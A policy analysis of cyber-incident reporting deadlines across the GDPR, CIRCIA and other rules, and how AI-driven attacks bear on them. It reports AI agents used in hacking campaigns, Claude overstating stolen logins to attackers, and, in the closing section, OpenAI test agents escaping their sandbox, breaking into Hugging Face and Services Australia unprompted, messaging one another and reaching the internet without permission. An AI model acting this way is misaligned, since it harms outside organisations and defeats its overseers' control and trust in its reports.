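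How much a shorter deadline would help therefore depends on the data. A few days can decide whether a thief with a stolen password or bank login gets into the account, but a patient whose medical history was stolen can do little on day 5 that wouldn't work as well on day 30. A sensible law might require a short warning within a week when login or payment details are involved, and the full letter within 30 days. Companies that couldn't yet tell whose details the thief had could warn everyone on the system, as investment firms must already do at 30 days. For other data, states would probably gain more by enforcing the 30-day deadline than by shortening it.

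## How the number of hours is chosen

The 72-hour limits in the GDPR and CIRCIA are compromises. An early draft of each law set the limit at 24 hours, but governments in Europe and companies in the United States objected that this was too short. We found plenty of bargaining in the records of the two debates, but no measurement of how long a company needs to investigate an attack.

### From 24 hours to 72 in Brussels

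A draft of the GDPR that leaked in December 2011 gave organisations 24 hours from establishing a breach to notify both the data protection authority and the people affected. *Proposed EC regulations require breach notification within 24 hours* (Dissent, 2011) quotes the text. The European Commission's official proposal of January 2012 kept the 24-hour deadline for notifying the authority, where possible, but set no number of hours for notifying individuals, according to Pinsent Masons' *Data breach notification rules should only apply where individuals are 'severely affected'*.

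In March 2012 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises the EU institutions on privacy, asked for a "more realistic time limit than 24 hours" and gave 72 hours as an example. Its only argument was that too strict a deadline might undermine the rules.

By 2013 a draft from the Council of the EU, where the member governments negotiate, also set the deadline at 72 hours. According to a footnote, the change followed criticism from 12 governments. Four of them (Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom) would have preferred no fixed number. The Commission, France, Italy and Luxembourg worried about a mismatch with a planned 24-hour rule for telecoms companies. Slovenia wanted the 72 hours to apply only to basic information, with the rest to follow. The footnotes give no reason for choosing 72 hours over 48 or 96.

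The governments also bargained over which breaches organisations would have to report. Pinsent Masons describes a leaked working paper that limited the duty to breaches likely to "severely affect" people. The final regulation has the longer deadline but covers almost every breach, so each side got part of what it wanted. Bloomberg Law's *EU Proposals for Dealing with Data Security Breaches* (2013) reports that some people called the draft the most lobbied legislation in EU history, and that few parts of it caused more consternation than the breach rules.

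### The same argument in Washington

The American debate began with a 2021 draft from leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee. It set a 24-hour limit and a penalty of 0.5 percent of the previous year's gross revenue, according to PubKGroup's *Lawmakers Drafting Federal Breach Notification Bill*. The bill the senators introduced that July kept the 24-hour limit, counted from "confirmation", and also required each new finding to be reported within 72 hours, according to Hunton's *Senators Introduce Cyber Incident Notification Act*.

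Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, wanted reports "ideally within 24 hours of detection", which would usually be earlier still. The main argument for speed, made in Just Security's *Congress Debates Cyber Incident Reporting Deadlines in the NDAA*, is that the sooner CISA hears of an attack, the sooner other companies can search their own networks for it.

A rival House bill barred CISA from requiring a report sooner than 72 hours after confirmation. Industry witnesses supported it at a hearing on 1 September 2021. Ronald Bushar of Mandiant, a company that investigates breaches, said that victims need outside help to analyse an attack, and that more time would mean fewer false alarms. Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute said that 24-hour reports would be "premature and likely erroneous". Miller (2021), speaking for a technology trade group in *Written Testimony of John S. Miller*,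 argued that a company may not know within a day whether it faces an attack or a network outage, and that news of a flaw might get out before anyone had fixed it.

These points are reasonable, but Miller supported the number with precedents rather than data. He cited the GDPR, German law and state rules such as New York's as "global best practices". He was therefore using a figure that European governments had reached by compromise as evidence for the same figure in the United States.

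Other precedents supported shorter deadlines, so either side could find support for its number. Just Security lists one-hour limits for federal agencies and some power companies, and a 12-hour limit that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had just set for pipelines. Nuclear plants had one, four or eight hours, depending on how far an attack had got.

Senators changed one limit to match others. A bill on federal agencies' own security gave the agencies five days to report a breach. Senator James Lankford called this "inconsistent" with the rules for private companies, and an amendment cut the limit to 72 hours (FedScoop, *FISMA reform bill amendment cuts agency breach notification period to 72 hours*).

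The final deadlines came from a second Senate committee, whose leaders, Gary Peters and Rob Portman, proposed 72 hours for reporting incidents and 24 for ransom payments. On 4 November 2021 Mark Warner, a sponsor of the 24-hour bill, joined them in introducing an amendment based on their text (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner joins Peters, Portman, & Collins in Introducing Amendment*, 2021). According to The Hill's *Language requiring companies to report cyberattacks left out of defense bill*, Congress left the provisions out of that year's defence act. It passed the same two deadlines in CIRCIA in March 2022.

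The supporters of 24 hours may have given up less than it seems, because the trigger changed too. The hypothetical hospital company with a clinic in Dublin had a reasonable belief on Tuesday at 14:00 and proof on Friday at 11:00. Its CIRCIA report was due on Friday at 14:00. Twenty-four hours from the proof would have ended on Saturday at 11:00, almost a day later. (The 24-hour bill also covered "potential" intrusions, so it might have required an earlier report in this case.)

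### From one hour to 72

Limits for reporting to governments vary even more widely between countries.

| Rule | Limit | Counted from | Incidents covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, network operators | 1 hour, or 30 minutes for "particularly major" incidents | Spotting the incident | Serious ones |
| India | 6 hours | Noticing the incident or hearing of it | A long list of types, including probes of critical systems |
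| Australia, critical infrastructure | 12 hours | Awareness | Those with a significant impact on an essential service (72 hours for lesser ones) |
| US banks | 36 hours | Determination | Those that materially disrupt the bank, or are reasonably likely to |
| CIRCIA | 72 hours | Reasonable belief | Substantial ones |

China's limits took effect in November 2025. The figures come from an article in The Register, quoted in *China slaps 1-hour deadline on reporting serious cyber incidents* (Dissent, 2025).

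The deadlines are hard to compare by hours alone, because a shorter deadline often comes with a shorter report. A US bank can meet its deadline with a phone call or an email, and its regulators prescribe no form. Australia accepts a spoken report first and a written one later. CIRCIA allows twice as long as the banking rule, but CISA's proposed report would require far more information.

Regulators can also give companies more time without changing the number of hours, as they did in the banking rule. They first proposed that the 36 hours start when a bank believed in good faith that it had a reportable incident. After banks and others commented, the regulators kept the 36 hours but started the clock when the bank determined that it had such an incident.

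### Starting from the purpose

In his November 2026 article, Healey argues that governments should have started by asking, "What actions and decisions is such information supposed to drive?" The answer should then determine both the deadline and the questions on the reporting form. He thinks attempts to align the rules will never succeed until governments know what they need the information for. He calls India's six-hour rule "especially onerous".

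His argument fits the variety of existing laws. The Atlantic Council's *Who's afraid of the SEC* notes that many of them have different aims. Under Healey's test, each of four common purposes calls for a rather different report.

**Helping the victim.** Ellis (2021), *Time for a National Cyber Incident Disclosure Requirement*, argues that companies should report attacks while the government still has time to help. For a hospital whose systems are failing, that means within hours. The report needs only a contact, the systems affected and the help required. But this purpose alone is a weak case for a mandatory limit, because a hospital that wants help already has good reason to call, and forcing an unwilling one to ask would do it little good.

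Compulsory reporting makes more sense when the purpose is to warn other organisations, because they get most of the benefit. They need to know which product the intruder exploited and what traces to look for, but not how many customers the victim has or what the attack cost it. A one-day limit is reasonable, but it should probably start when the victim learns how the intruder got in. A warning sent before then may contain nothing useful, and one sent three days afterwards may arrive after the next attack.

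**Informing investors.** Shareholders need to know how the incident will affect the business, which takes longer to work out. They have little use for technical details, which could help other attackers if published. A public filing can also interfere with an investigation. Hondagneu-Messner, McInerney and Raul (2022), in *‘Cyclops Blink’ Shows Why the SEC’s Proposed Cybersecurity Disclosure Rule Could Undermine*, criticised the SEC's proposal because it made no exception for active law enforcement investigations. The final rule allows a delay if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Its deadline of four business days after the company decides an incident is material suits informing investors much better than it would suit issuing a warning.

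A government compiling statistics on which attacks are becoming more common can wait a month or more for reports. It needs complete answers in the same categories from everyone, and guesses made on the third day would make its figures less accurate. Questions about causes, costs, failed defences and whether the attacker used AI belong in this later report.

CIRCIA puts most of this into one report, so the hypothetical water utility would have to send the urgent and the less urgent details by the same Thursday. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes changes to CISA's voluntary form that remove duplicate questions and help analysts decide which reports to read first. The changes should help with warnings, but they don't separate the urgent questions from the rest.

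Healey's test can show that a limit is far too long or too short for its purpose, but it can't be used to choose between 24 and 36 hours. That choice would require measuring how soon attackers reuse a method on someone else and how soon victims learn each fact on the form. CISA's mandatory reports should eventually provide some of this data, because they would include the dates an attack began and the victim detected it.

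The test could also worsen one of industry's main complaints, since four purposes might mean four reports. Staged reporting under a single law, as in NIS2, avoids part of this problem if each stage adds to the same record.

### Whether shorter limits bring better reports

We found no study that compares reports of similar incidents under different deadlines. The claim that short deadlines produce unreliable reports comes mostly from companies and their lawyers. *Cyber Proposals Should Reject Impractical Obligations and Victim Shaming*, from the law firm Wiley, argues that in many incidents 24 hours is too short to report facts reliably. That is plausible, but the objection applies as much to long forms as to short deadlines, because a company can report that it has a problem before it can explain the attack.

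In a British survey by the training company VinciWorks, only 10 percent of professionals were confident that their organisations could meet the 24-hour limit in the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and 38 percent had never tested their procedures (SC Media UK's *UK organizations lack confidence in meeting new 24-hour cyber incident reporting deadline*). The survey shows how ready they felt but did not examine what their reports would contain. They may not have long to prepare, because the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November 2026 (Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

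CIP-008-6, a security standard for the American power grid, gives companies one hour to report the most serious incidents. In the standard's first four years they filed 16 reports, none of which met its definition of a reportable incident, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026). Perhaps there were no such incidents, but reporting was inconsistent before the current standard. Utilities' reports to the Department of Energy differed from those that reached the body that writes the grid standards, which helped prompt federal regulators to act. A one-hour limit produces little information if very few incidents meet the threshold for reporting.

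Long limits don't guarantee good reports either. Many victim notices arrive months after a breach and still don't explain how it happened.

Governments could measure the effect of changing a limit with little extra work. TSA, for instance, doubled its 12-hour limit for pipelines to 24 hours in 2022. Before and after the change, an agency could count how many questions companies left blank, how many answers they later corrected, and how many reports led to a warning. If a longer limit sharply reduced the blanks but made the warnings too late to use, it would not be worth the delay.

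### One power company, five reports

The American rules overlap because each agency wrote its own. Healey cites a 2023 count by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which found 22 federal agencies with reporting requirements, using 13 forms and 10 websites. Only three of them accepted another agency's form. The count leaves out state and foreign rules.

A hypothetical electricity company is listed on a US stock exchange and also runs a major gas pipeline. At 08:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, it discovers that an intruder has shut down control systems for both the grid and the pipeline. It recognises at once that it must report the incident to the government, and on Wednesday its executives decide that it is material to investors. We assume CIRCIA's rule is in force as proposed and the other rules haven't changed.

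| Report | Recipient | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Form OE-417 | Department of Energy | Monday 1 March, 09:00 |
| CIP-008-6 | The electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and CISA | Monday 1 March, 09:00 |
| TSA pipeline directive | CISA | Tuesday 2 March, 08:00 |
| CIRCIA | CISA | Thursday 4 March, 08:00 |
| SEC filing | The public | Tuesday 9 March |

If a nuclear plant were on the same network, the company could also have to report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also within an hour. If the intruder took customers' private information, the company would have to notify the victims too.

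CISA appears three times in the table, so three laws could require the company to tell the same agency about the same attack. The first two reports are easier to combine. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities, notes that companies can already submit CIP-008-6 reports on Form OE-417. That works partly because both are due at about the same time.

CIRCIA's exception for companies that report to another agency is less likely to help, because a report written in an hour can't contain most of what CISA asks for. To qualify, the company would have to send the Department of Energy a much fuller update in time for CISA's deadline. Aligning the deadlines would therefore save the company little work unless the agencies also aligned their questions.

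Companies have complained for years about overlapping reporting rules. In the latest account, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, representatives of energy, finance and health care identified rules they considered conflicting or redundant (Geller, 2026, *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*). Financial companies said one incident could require a report to the credit union regulator within 72 hours, a CIRCIA report within 24 to 72 hours and an SEC filing within four business days, and that each rule defines a reportable incident differently.

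The GAO's evidence is thin, as Ampyx Cyber cautions. It comes from one three-hour discussion among six people, only two of whom represented energy. But electric, gas, oil and water groups made the same complaint at CISA's public meetings in June 2026. A separate GAO review counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations. Of the 19 it assigned to energy, only two require incident reports. Most of a power company's overlapping duties therefore come from rules for other industries or for companies in general, and energy regulators can't remove those duties by themselves.

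### Attempts to align the rules

The 2023 DHS report recommended that agencies adopt a common definition of a reportable incident, a model 72-hour deadline and a common form where feasible. It also proposed studying the use of a single website for reports. Much of this would save companies work without reducing the information the government receives. But the recommendations didn't bind the agencies, some of which are independent of the White House, and the GAO's panel still found conflicts three years later.

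In 2022 an industry coalition led by the Cyber Threat Alliance and the Institute for Security and Technology wrote a model reporting format for CISA to build on. The institute's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2023) adapted it for use in other countries. A common form reduces retyping, but if agencies have different reporting triggers, a company still has to decide for each agency whether and when to send it.

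The White House promised in September 2026 that CIRCIA's final rule, which is still under review, would fit existing requirements, Federal News Network reported. The best test of that promise will be whether CISA's agreements with other agencies include the SEC, the Department of Energy and the bank regulators.

The European Commission proposed a more ambitious change in November 2025, in a package called the digital omnibus. Companies would file reports under several EU laws, including the GDPR and NIS2, through a single entry point run by the EU's cybersecurity agency. The GDPR's deadline for notifying the authority would rise from 72 hours to 96, and only breaches likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk would have to be reported to it. This revives the idea behind the leaked working paper of a decade earlier. The European Parliament and the Council must approve the changes,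 and the 72-hour limit applies until they take effect.

The single entry point seems the more useful part of the proposal. A hospital group could report to its cybersecurity and privacy authorities in one place, although NIS2 would still require an early warning within 24 hours. The case for a 96-hour deadline is weaker because the GDPR already lets organisations report in phases and explain a delay, so those that need more time can usually take it. Raising the threshold would spare authorities many minor reports, but it would also let a company avoid reporting a breach by underestimating the risk.

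Some people think aligning the reporting rules is becoming less important because AI can take over much of the work of complying with inefficient ones (Pearl, 2026, *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*). AI could fill in 13 forms from one set of facts, which would remove much of the objection to separate reports for separate purposes. It is less helpful for judging whether an incident is legally "substantial" or "material", and the company remains responsible for that judgement. If AI makes reports easier to write, agencies may also receive many more of them and will need their own tools to find the few that call for a warning.

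## Attacks carried out with AI

AI can speed up an attack far more than it can speed up the victim's report. Criminals and governments already use it to break into networks quickly and to attack many targets at once. Some extortionists also seem to use it to forge evidence of thefts that never happened.

### How fast attacks move

The measured speed of an attack depends on which two events the researcher times. The security company ReliaQuest's *2026 annual cyber threat report* (2026) gives the time intruders took in 2025 to get from first access to another machine on the network. The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks* includes a different measure, the time intruders spend inside a network before anyone detects them.

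Casovan's *Agentified cyberattacks* quotes counts from the head of Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic. The counts concern two newly published flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use. Researchers found the flaws with the help of AI, and PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October 2026.

| From | To | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access | Another machine on the network | 34 minutes on average, 4 at the fastest | ReliaQuest |
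| First access | Data leaving the network | As little as 6 minutes | ReliaQuest |
| First access | Follow-on activity, often by a second group | 22 seconds | The National CIO Review |
| First access | Detection | 14 days (median), 122 days in espionage cases | The National CIO Review |
| Announcement of the PHP flaws | Tens of thousands of attempts to exploit them | 45 minutes | Casovan |

The last row counts attempts, most of which presumably failed. Cloudflare also saw thousands of attempts in the 10 hours before the announcement. Word of the flaws had leaked early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026).

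Microsoft's yearly *Digital Defense Report* (2026), which draws on security data from the company's customers and partners, also concludes that AI is "compressing attack timelines". Coker (2026) reports in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* that the stage after the break-in now takes minutes. Microsoft's data run from July 2025 to June 2026, according to its *CISO Cheat Sheet* (2026), so they predate the PHP flaws.

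These speeds also have causes other than AI. ReliaQuest links the faster spread to intruders who start with valid logins for powerful accounts. The 22-second figure reflects one criminal preparing the access and another using it at once. AI may have helped with both, but an administrator's stolen password would speed up an attack with or without AI.

According to ReliaQuest, intruders take an average of 34 minutes after breaking in to reach a second machine. A 72-hour reporting deadline is about 127 times as long, and no realistic deadline would require a report before the average intruder gets that far. Even if a law gave victims one hour from the break-in itself, the report would be due 26 minutes too late.

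The 14 days before detection matter more than the length of the reporting deadline. If a company detects an intruder on day 14 and reasonably believes straight away that the incident is reportable, it would have until day 17 to tell CISA. A 24-hour limit would bring that forward to day 15. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Almost half of ransomware victims have data stolen*, reports that nearly half of victims lose data before they can detect the intrusion. Their data is stolen before any reporting deadline starts.

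### What a report can still do

Reporting a fast attack to the government doesn't stop it, because CISA doesn't control the victim's network. By the time an official reads the report, the victim's own staff or software have either cut the intruder off or failed to. This was also true when people did all the hacking. Faster attacks are a good reason to invest in automatic defences, but they don't by themselves show that a 72-hour deadline is too long.

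An incident report is more useful to the next target than to the victim. AI has changed this less than break-in times measured in minutes suggest, because a campaign lasts much longer than a single break-in. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a campaign that began on 25 September 2026. Over the next few weeks, a hacker used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites, and the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The AI models cost the hacker about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in.

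Outside researchers discovered that campaign. If an early victim had noticed the intrusion and told CISA within 72 hours how the agents got in, CISA could have warned hundreds of companies that the agents hadn't reached yet, provided the agents were using the same methods elsewhere.

When a software flaw is newly published, the first warning comes from whoever maintains the software. Victims can then report that attackers are successfully exploiting it. On 21 October CISA said it had not yet seen anyone exploit the PHP flaws. On 26 October it added them to its catalogue of flaws under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems (Lake, 2026, *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*). A company that detected a break-in through PHP on 21 October and took the full 72 hours to report it would have done so on 24 October, two days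 before CISA added the flaws to its catalogue.

Some warnings stay useful for weeks. In late August 2026 the lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh, in *AI-enhanced nation state cyber threats may be systemic*, recommended a CISA advisory about malicious activity in July against more than 100 water systems exposed to the internet. It isn't clear whether AI was involved in that activity. The advisory told utilities to reduce their exposure and secure remote access. This was still good advice a month later for any utility with the same weakness, though it would have been more useful in July.

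Investigators work even more slowly. A malware sample is about as useful to them on the third day as on the first, but a payment address may be less useful by then because attackers can move the money.

Outside help can also matter to the victim if an attack lasts long enough. On 18 October the founder of OpenCode, an AI coding platform, posted on X that an autonomous AI model had been attacking OpenCode's systems continuously for 48 hours. According to Forlini, the intruder got into the accounts of 1.4 percent of users and spent their money, up to $1,700 in some cases. No law required the founder to post, but the post let other companies read about the attack at least a day before a 72-hour reporting deadline would have expired.

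### How large "Black October" was

The security industry calls that month's wave of attacks and disclosures "Black October". The best evidence of its size is a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms in Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Most reported large increases, many of them between 30 and 100 percent. The table gives some of the firms' answers.

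| Firm | What it counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers for response teams | Fivefold increase |
| Sygnia | Attacks | Three times October 2025 |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Threefold increase |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on October 2025, with severe ones level |
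| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% on October 2025 |
| Sophos and Huntress | Incidents | Flat on October 2025 |

The largest increases are mostly in calls and requests, which can rise without more breaches because headlines about a wave of attacks worry customers. Many of these firms also sell protection against hackers, so alarm about attacks in October helps their sales. But marketing doesn't easily explain why some firms turned paying customers away. Sophos's billable hours rose by 23 percent even though its number of incidents didn't, so each case may have taken more work.

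The rise began before October. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) found that ransomware incidents reported to the company rose by 38 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. Among the cases where Beazley could tell how the intruders got in, the share that started with an exploited flaw in an internet-facing service doubled to 28 percent. Another security company, Check Point, counted a record 2,830 ransomware victims in the third quarter, according to *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026).

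### How firmly AI is tied to it

Evidence of AI use is strong for some of these attacks but limited for others. It is strongest for the campaign against 1,200 websites, where researchers identified the models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, and estimated the cost. In Japan, according to Casovan, a security team found that hackers had allegedly misused an AI security-testing tool against the internet company GMO and then demanded $50 million.

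The PHP flaws are a weaker example of attacks carried out with AI. AI helped researchers find the flaws, but that doesn't show that attackers used AI to exploit them. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

Casovan also lists attacks on hospitals in New Mexico and Ohio as AI incidents, but gives no evidence that AI was involved in either. Thieves took $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October. Claims Journal mentions the theft alongside breaches attributed to AI but doesn't explain the connection. Lake adds that some of the month's incidents came from human error, and that in others an AI developer's own model did something nobody had authorised.

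The Reuters survey doesn't show whether AI contributed to the rise, because the firms counted incidents of every kind. Several experts in these articles believe that AI agents have made hackers much more effective, and the cost of $50 per break-in supports that view. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek is more cautious, because his firm saw an increase in minor intrusions but not in severe ones. AI very probably contributed to the rise, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

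### Whether responders and agencies coped

Incident response firms could not meet all the demand for help. Sygnia, an Israeli company, turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. Palo Alto Networks described "an acute capacity crunch" across the industry.

A shortage of investigators affects some deadlines more than others. Suppose a New York bank finds ransomware on its servers and can't hire anyone to examine them for a week. If CIRCIA's rule were in force as proposed, the bank's 72 hours would start almost at once, because they run from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, which doesn't require an expert's confirmation. Under New York's financial rule, the bank might argue that the deadline hadn't started because it couldn't yet determine what had happened. The GDPR lets a company give reasons for a late report, and a regulator might accept that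 every qualified firm was busy. In a month with many attacks, when a warning would help the most companies, reports would probably be delayed most under the rules whose deadlines start later.

One American company that Sygnia had turned away agreed to pay its extortionists, but they replied that they were too busy and would return when they had capacity. The 24 hours that CIRCIA allows for reporting a ransom payment wouldn't have started until the payment went through.

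We found no figures on how many reports CISA or its counterparts in other countries received in October, or how quickly they dealt with them. Reporting under CIRCIA was still voluntary, so CISA hasn't yet had to handle mandatory reports under the law. In 2024, the agency estimated that it would receive 210,525 reports through 2033. If the typical increases seen in October lasted, and applied equally to the incidents that companies must report, the total would be roughly 270,000 to 420,000. But CIRCIA covers only substantial incidents, so if Rapid7's experience is typical and the number of severe cases is holding steady, the number of mandatory reports might hardly change.

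### Faked proof of theft

Extortionists often send a sample of the stolen files, known as proof of life, to show that they have the data. In November 2026, Hengesbaugh, who heads the data and cyber practice at the law firm Baker McKenzie, warned in *Companies face cyber pain as hackers press AI advantage* that some of these samples are misleading. A company may receive an extortion note and find its name on a gang's website, then discover that the sample contains someone else's data. Other samples may look like the company's own data at first glance, but their format and structure match nothing the company uses, and they appear to be AI-generated.

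Hengesbaugh therefore advises companies to verify the facts before they send privacy notifications. He names no victims and gives no numbers, so it is unclear how common forged samples are. The problem is plausible, though, because a forger with an AI model can quickly produce thousands of realistic customer records, with less work and a more convincing result than without one.

False alarms also happen without forgery. In August 2026 a hacking group released what it said was customer data from Carhartt, an American clothing company. Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people when their email address appears in a breach. He found nearly 25 million addresses in the files, and he says that a similar number published by at least one website is wrong (Hunt, 2026, *A Cautionary Tale About Data Breach Claims, Verification and Carhartt*).

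The files followed the layout of TPC-DS, a public benchmark for testing databases, which comes with a program that generates invented customers. Hunt's AI assistant recognised the layout within minutes, but it first concluded that the files came from Carhartt's real customer database. Nothing suggests that AI made the files, or that the hackers knew what they had. A company that relied on the first count might have written to millions of invented customers.

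### When checking becomes delay

An insurer that receives a sample of 50 records can look up the policy numbers in its database. If none exist, the sample is probably fake. If all 50 match current customers, the insurer has a breach, although the data could have come from an older theft or from a supplier. The insurer can do this check in an afternoon, without waiting for a full investigation.

The values in the records are better evidence than their format. Hengesbaugh's example rests partly on files that look wrong, but thieves can use AI to sort stolen data into tables that the victim has never seen. A company that dismissed a sample because of its layout could overlook a real theft. A fake sample doesn't rule out a break-in either, because an intruder who found little of value might forge the rest.

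Regulators allow time for checking but expect it to be short. A company that suspects a fake might use that suspicion as a reason to wait a week. As Intercontinental Exchange found, a delay isn't excused because the company's assessment later proves correct.

Hengesbaugh's advice is about privacy notices, where it is soundest because a false notice alarms customers and is hard to take back. Applying it the same way to CIRCIA reports would be a mistake. If the insurer has other signs of an intrusion, it can tell CISA that it hasn't verified the sample and correct the report later. Even an unverified sample could help CISA if the same gang is sending similar ones to other companies.

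Some of his other suggestions would slow reporting more. He thinks companies should consider relaxing contracts that require suppliers to tell them about merely possible breaches, so that a supplier must report only when it has reason to believe a breach affects the company's data or threatens its network. He also points out that a vague message to all customers may start their own reporting deadlines and take up their staff's time before they can do anything.

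Both suggestions would reduce false alarms for overworked security teams. But they leave the decision to the supplier, which may prefer not to alarm its customers. A supplier could instead warn its customers and state plainly what it doesn't know yet. Under the GDPR guidelines, such a warning probably wouldn't make the customer "aware" of a breach, but it would give the customer a reason to check its own logs.

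Hengesbaugh also suggests that attacks have become so common that an incident investors would have considered material a few years ago might not be material today. That may be right for intrusions with little effect, which investors now expect. It is less convincing for costly ones, because a $50 million loss is just as large however many competitors were hacked that month. If companies widely adopted this argument, they would disclose a smaller share of attacks during a surge, and investors would find the surge harder to detect.

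### The espionage campaign of 2025

An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 showed that the company providing an AI model may learn of an attack before the victims do. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a small number of cases.

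PwC's *The dawn of AI-orchestrated cyberattacks* lists what the agent did, from searching for weaknesses to collecting logins and taking data out. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, so this was an AI-operated attack that people intended.

Anthropic gave these dates:

- In mid-September 2025 it detected suspicious activity.
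- Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.
- On 13 November it published its account, about two months after the detection.

Each target would have seen only the traffic on its own network, but Anthropic could see the requests that one group of accounts made about all of the targets, including those where the attack failed. Reports under CIRCIA could not have given CISA all of this information, because failed attempts aren't reportable and victims might not have noticed some successful attacks for months. None of the laws on victims' reports required Anthropic to warn anyone.

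The two-month delay before publication mattered less than the warnings in September, which the organisations most at risk could act on. But the public account was of little use as a warning to companies outside the group of 30, because it contained no network addresses or other technical traces they could have searched for. Some security researchers criticised it for this omission.

A provider also sees only the requests made to its own models, and a hacker can divide the work between several models, as in the campaign against 1,200 websites. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on private machines, where no provider sees the requests. Forlini quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University as saying that attackers can use open models of similar ability, which are cheaper but harder to set up. Providers may therefore catch many attackers who want convenience but miss careful ones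 who are willing to do the extra work.

Anthropic found that Claude sometimes overstated its results to the attackers, for example by claiming to have logins that didn't work. A criminal who relied on such an agent might unknowingly demand a ransom for data that nobody had stolen.

### Faster sharing of technical warnings

One response to faster attacks is to share warnings automatically. When one company's software identifies a malicious file or network address, it can send the details in a standard format to other companies, whose software blocks the same thing within minutes. No lawyer has to decide whether the incident is "substantial", and the warning doesn't have to name the victim. Combining data from different systems also lets defenders see patterns that no single system would reveal, according to Microsoft's 2026 report.

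Automated sharing of warnings is the only common proposal that works at close to the speed of the attacks, but getting companies to take part is difficult. CISA started an automated sharing service in 2016, and in 2024 its parent department's inspector general found that the number of warnings shared had fallen by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, largely because one major contributor had stopped. Attackers who use AI can also change their addresses and rewrite their software for each target, so that traces from one victim don't match those from the next. If the system blocks automatically, someone could feed it false traces to make companies block a legitimate service.

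Information about which product the attackers exploited stays useful for longer, because they can't change the victims' software. Once an analyst has checked the product and version in a report, CISA could send them out automatically, without the victim's name.

### A question about AI

Nobody can say what share of the Black October incidents involved AI, which is a good reason to ask victims about it, although most of them couldn't say either. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, warns that ordinary forensic tools and logs "were never designed to capture the internal logic of autonomous AI agents".

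The speed of an attack is weak evidence that AI carried it out. A victim who sees an intruder reach a second machine in four minutes might conclude that it was AI, when the intruder simply had an administrator's password. It would therefore be useful to ask victims how they know AI was involved. A warning from the model's provider, or instructions to an AI agent left on a server, would be much better evidence than the attack's speed. CISA could then count the well-supported cases separately.

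### Shorter deadlines

A shorter deadline would make the most difference in a long campaign. If the agents in the campaign against 1,200 websites worked at a steady pace for three weeks, they tried about 57 sites a day. If the first victim's report had reached CISA two days sooner, after 24 hours instead of 72, a warning could have gone to about 114 more companies before the agents tried them. At the campaign's success rate of roughly 8 percent, that might have prevented nine or ten break-ins. This best case requires the victim to notice the attack immediately and know how the agents got in, CISA to send the warning the same day, and the companies to act on it.

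Earlier reporting would burden victims in the first day after they discover an attack, when some victims in October couldn't find anyone to help them. A short early warning like the one in NIS2 would limit that burden, but Congress would have to change CIRCIA first.

Congress could get part of the same benefit by setting a deadline for CISA's own warnings. If the agency takes four days to send one, a one-day limit would save three days, compared with two days from cutting the victim's reporting deadline from 72 hours to 24. It also wouldn't take anyone away from responding to the attack.

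## When the attacker is an AI developer's own agent

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into other organisations' computers, although nobody at the company had told them to. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, noticed the intrusion within days. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, learned of the break-in to its systems only when OpenAI emailed it almost three months later. We found no breach-reporting law that clearly required OpenAI to tell either organisation.

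### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well an AI model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their isolated test environment through previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI hosted there, then attacked Hugging Face because they guessed that it held material about the test. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

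According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had two early alerts. On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On Sunday 5 July, after an internal service had crashed, a second alert led staff to discover that an intruder had administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, rebuilt it, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

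In late May, another team had already seen an agent leaving messages for other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July alert didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. By 8 July agents were online again.

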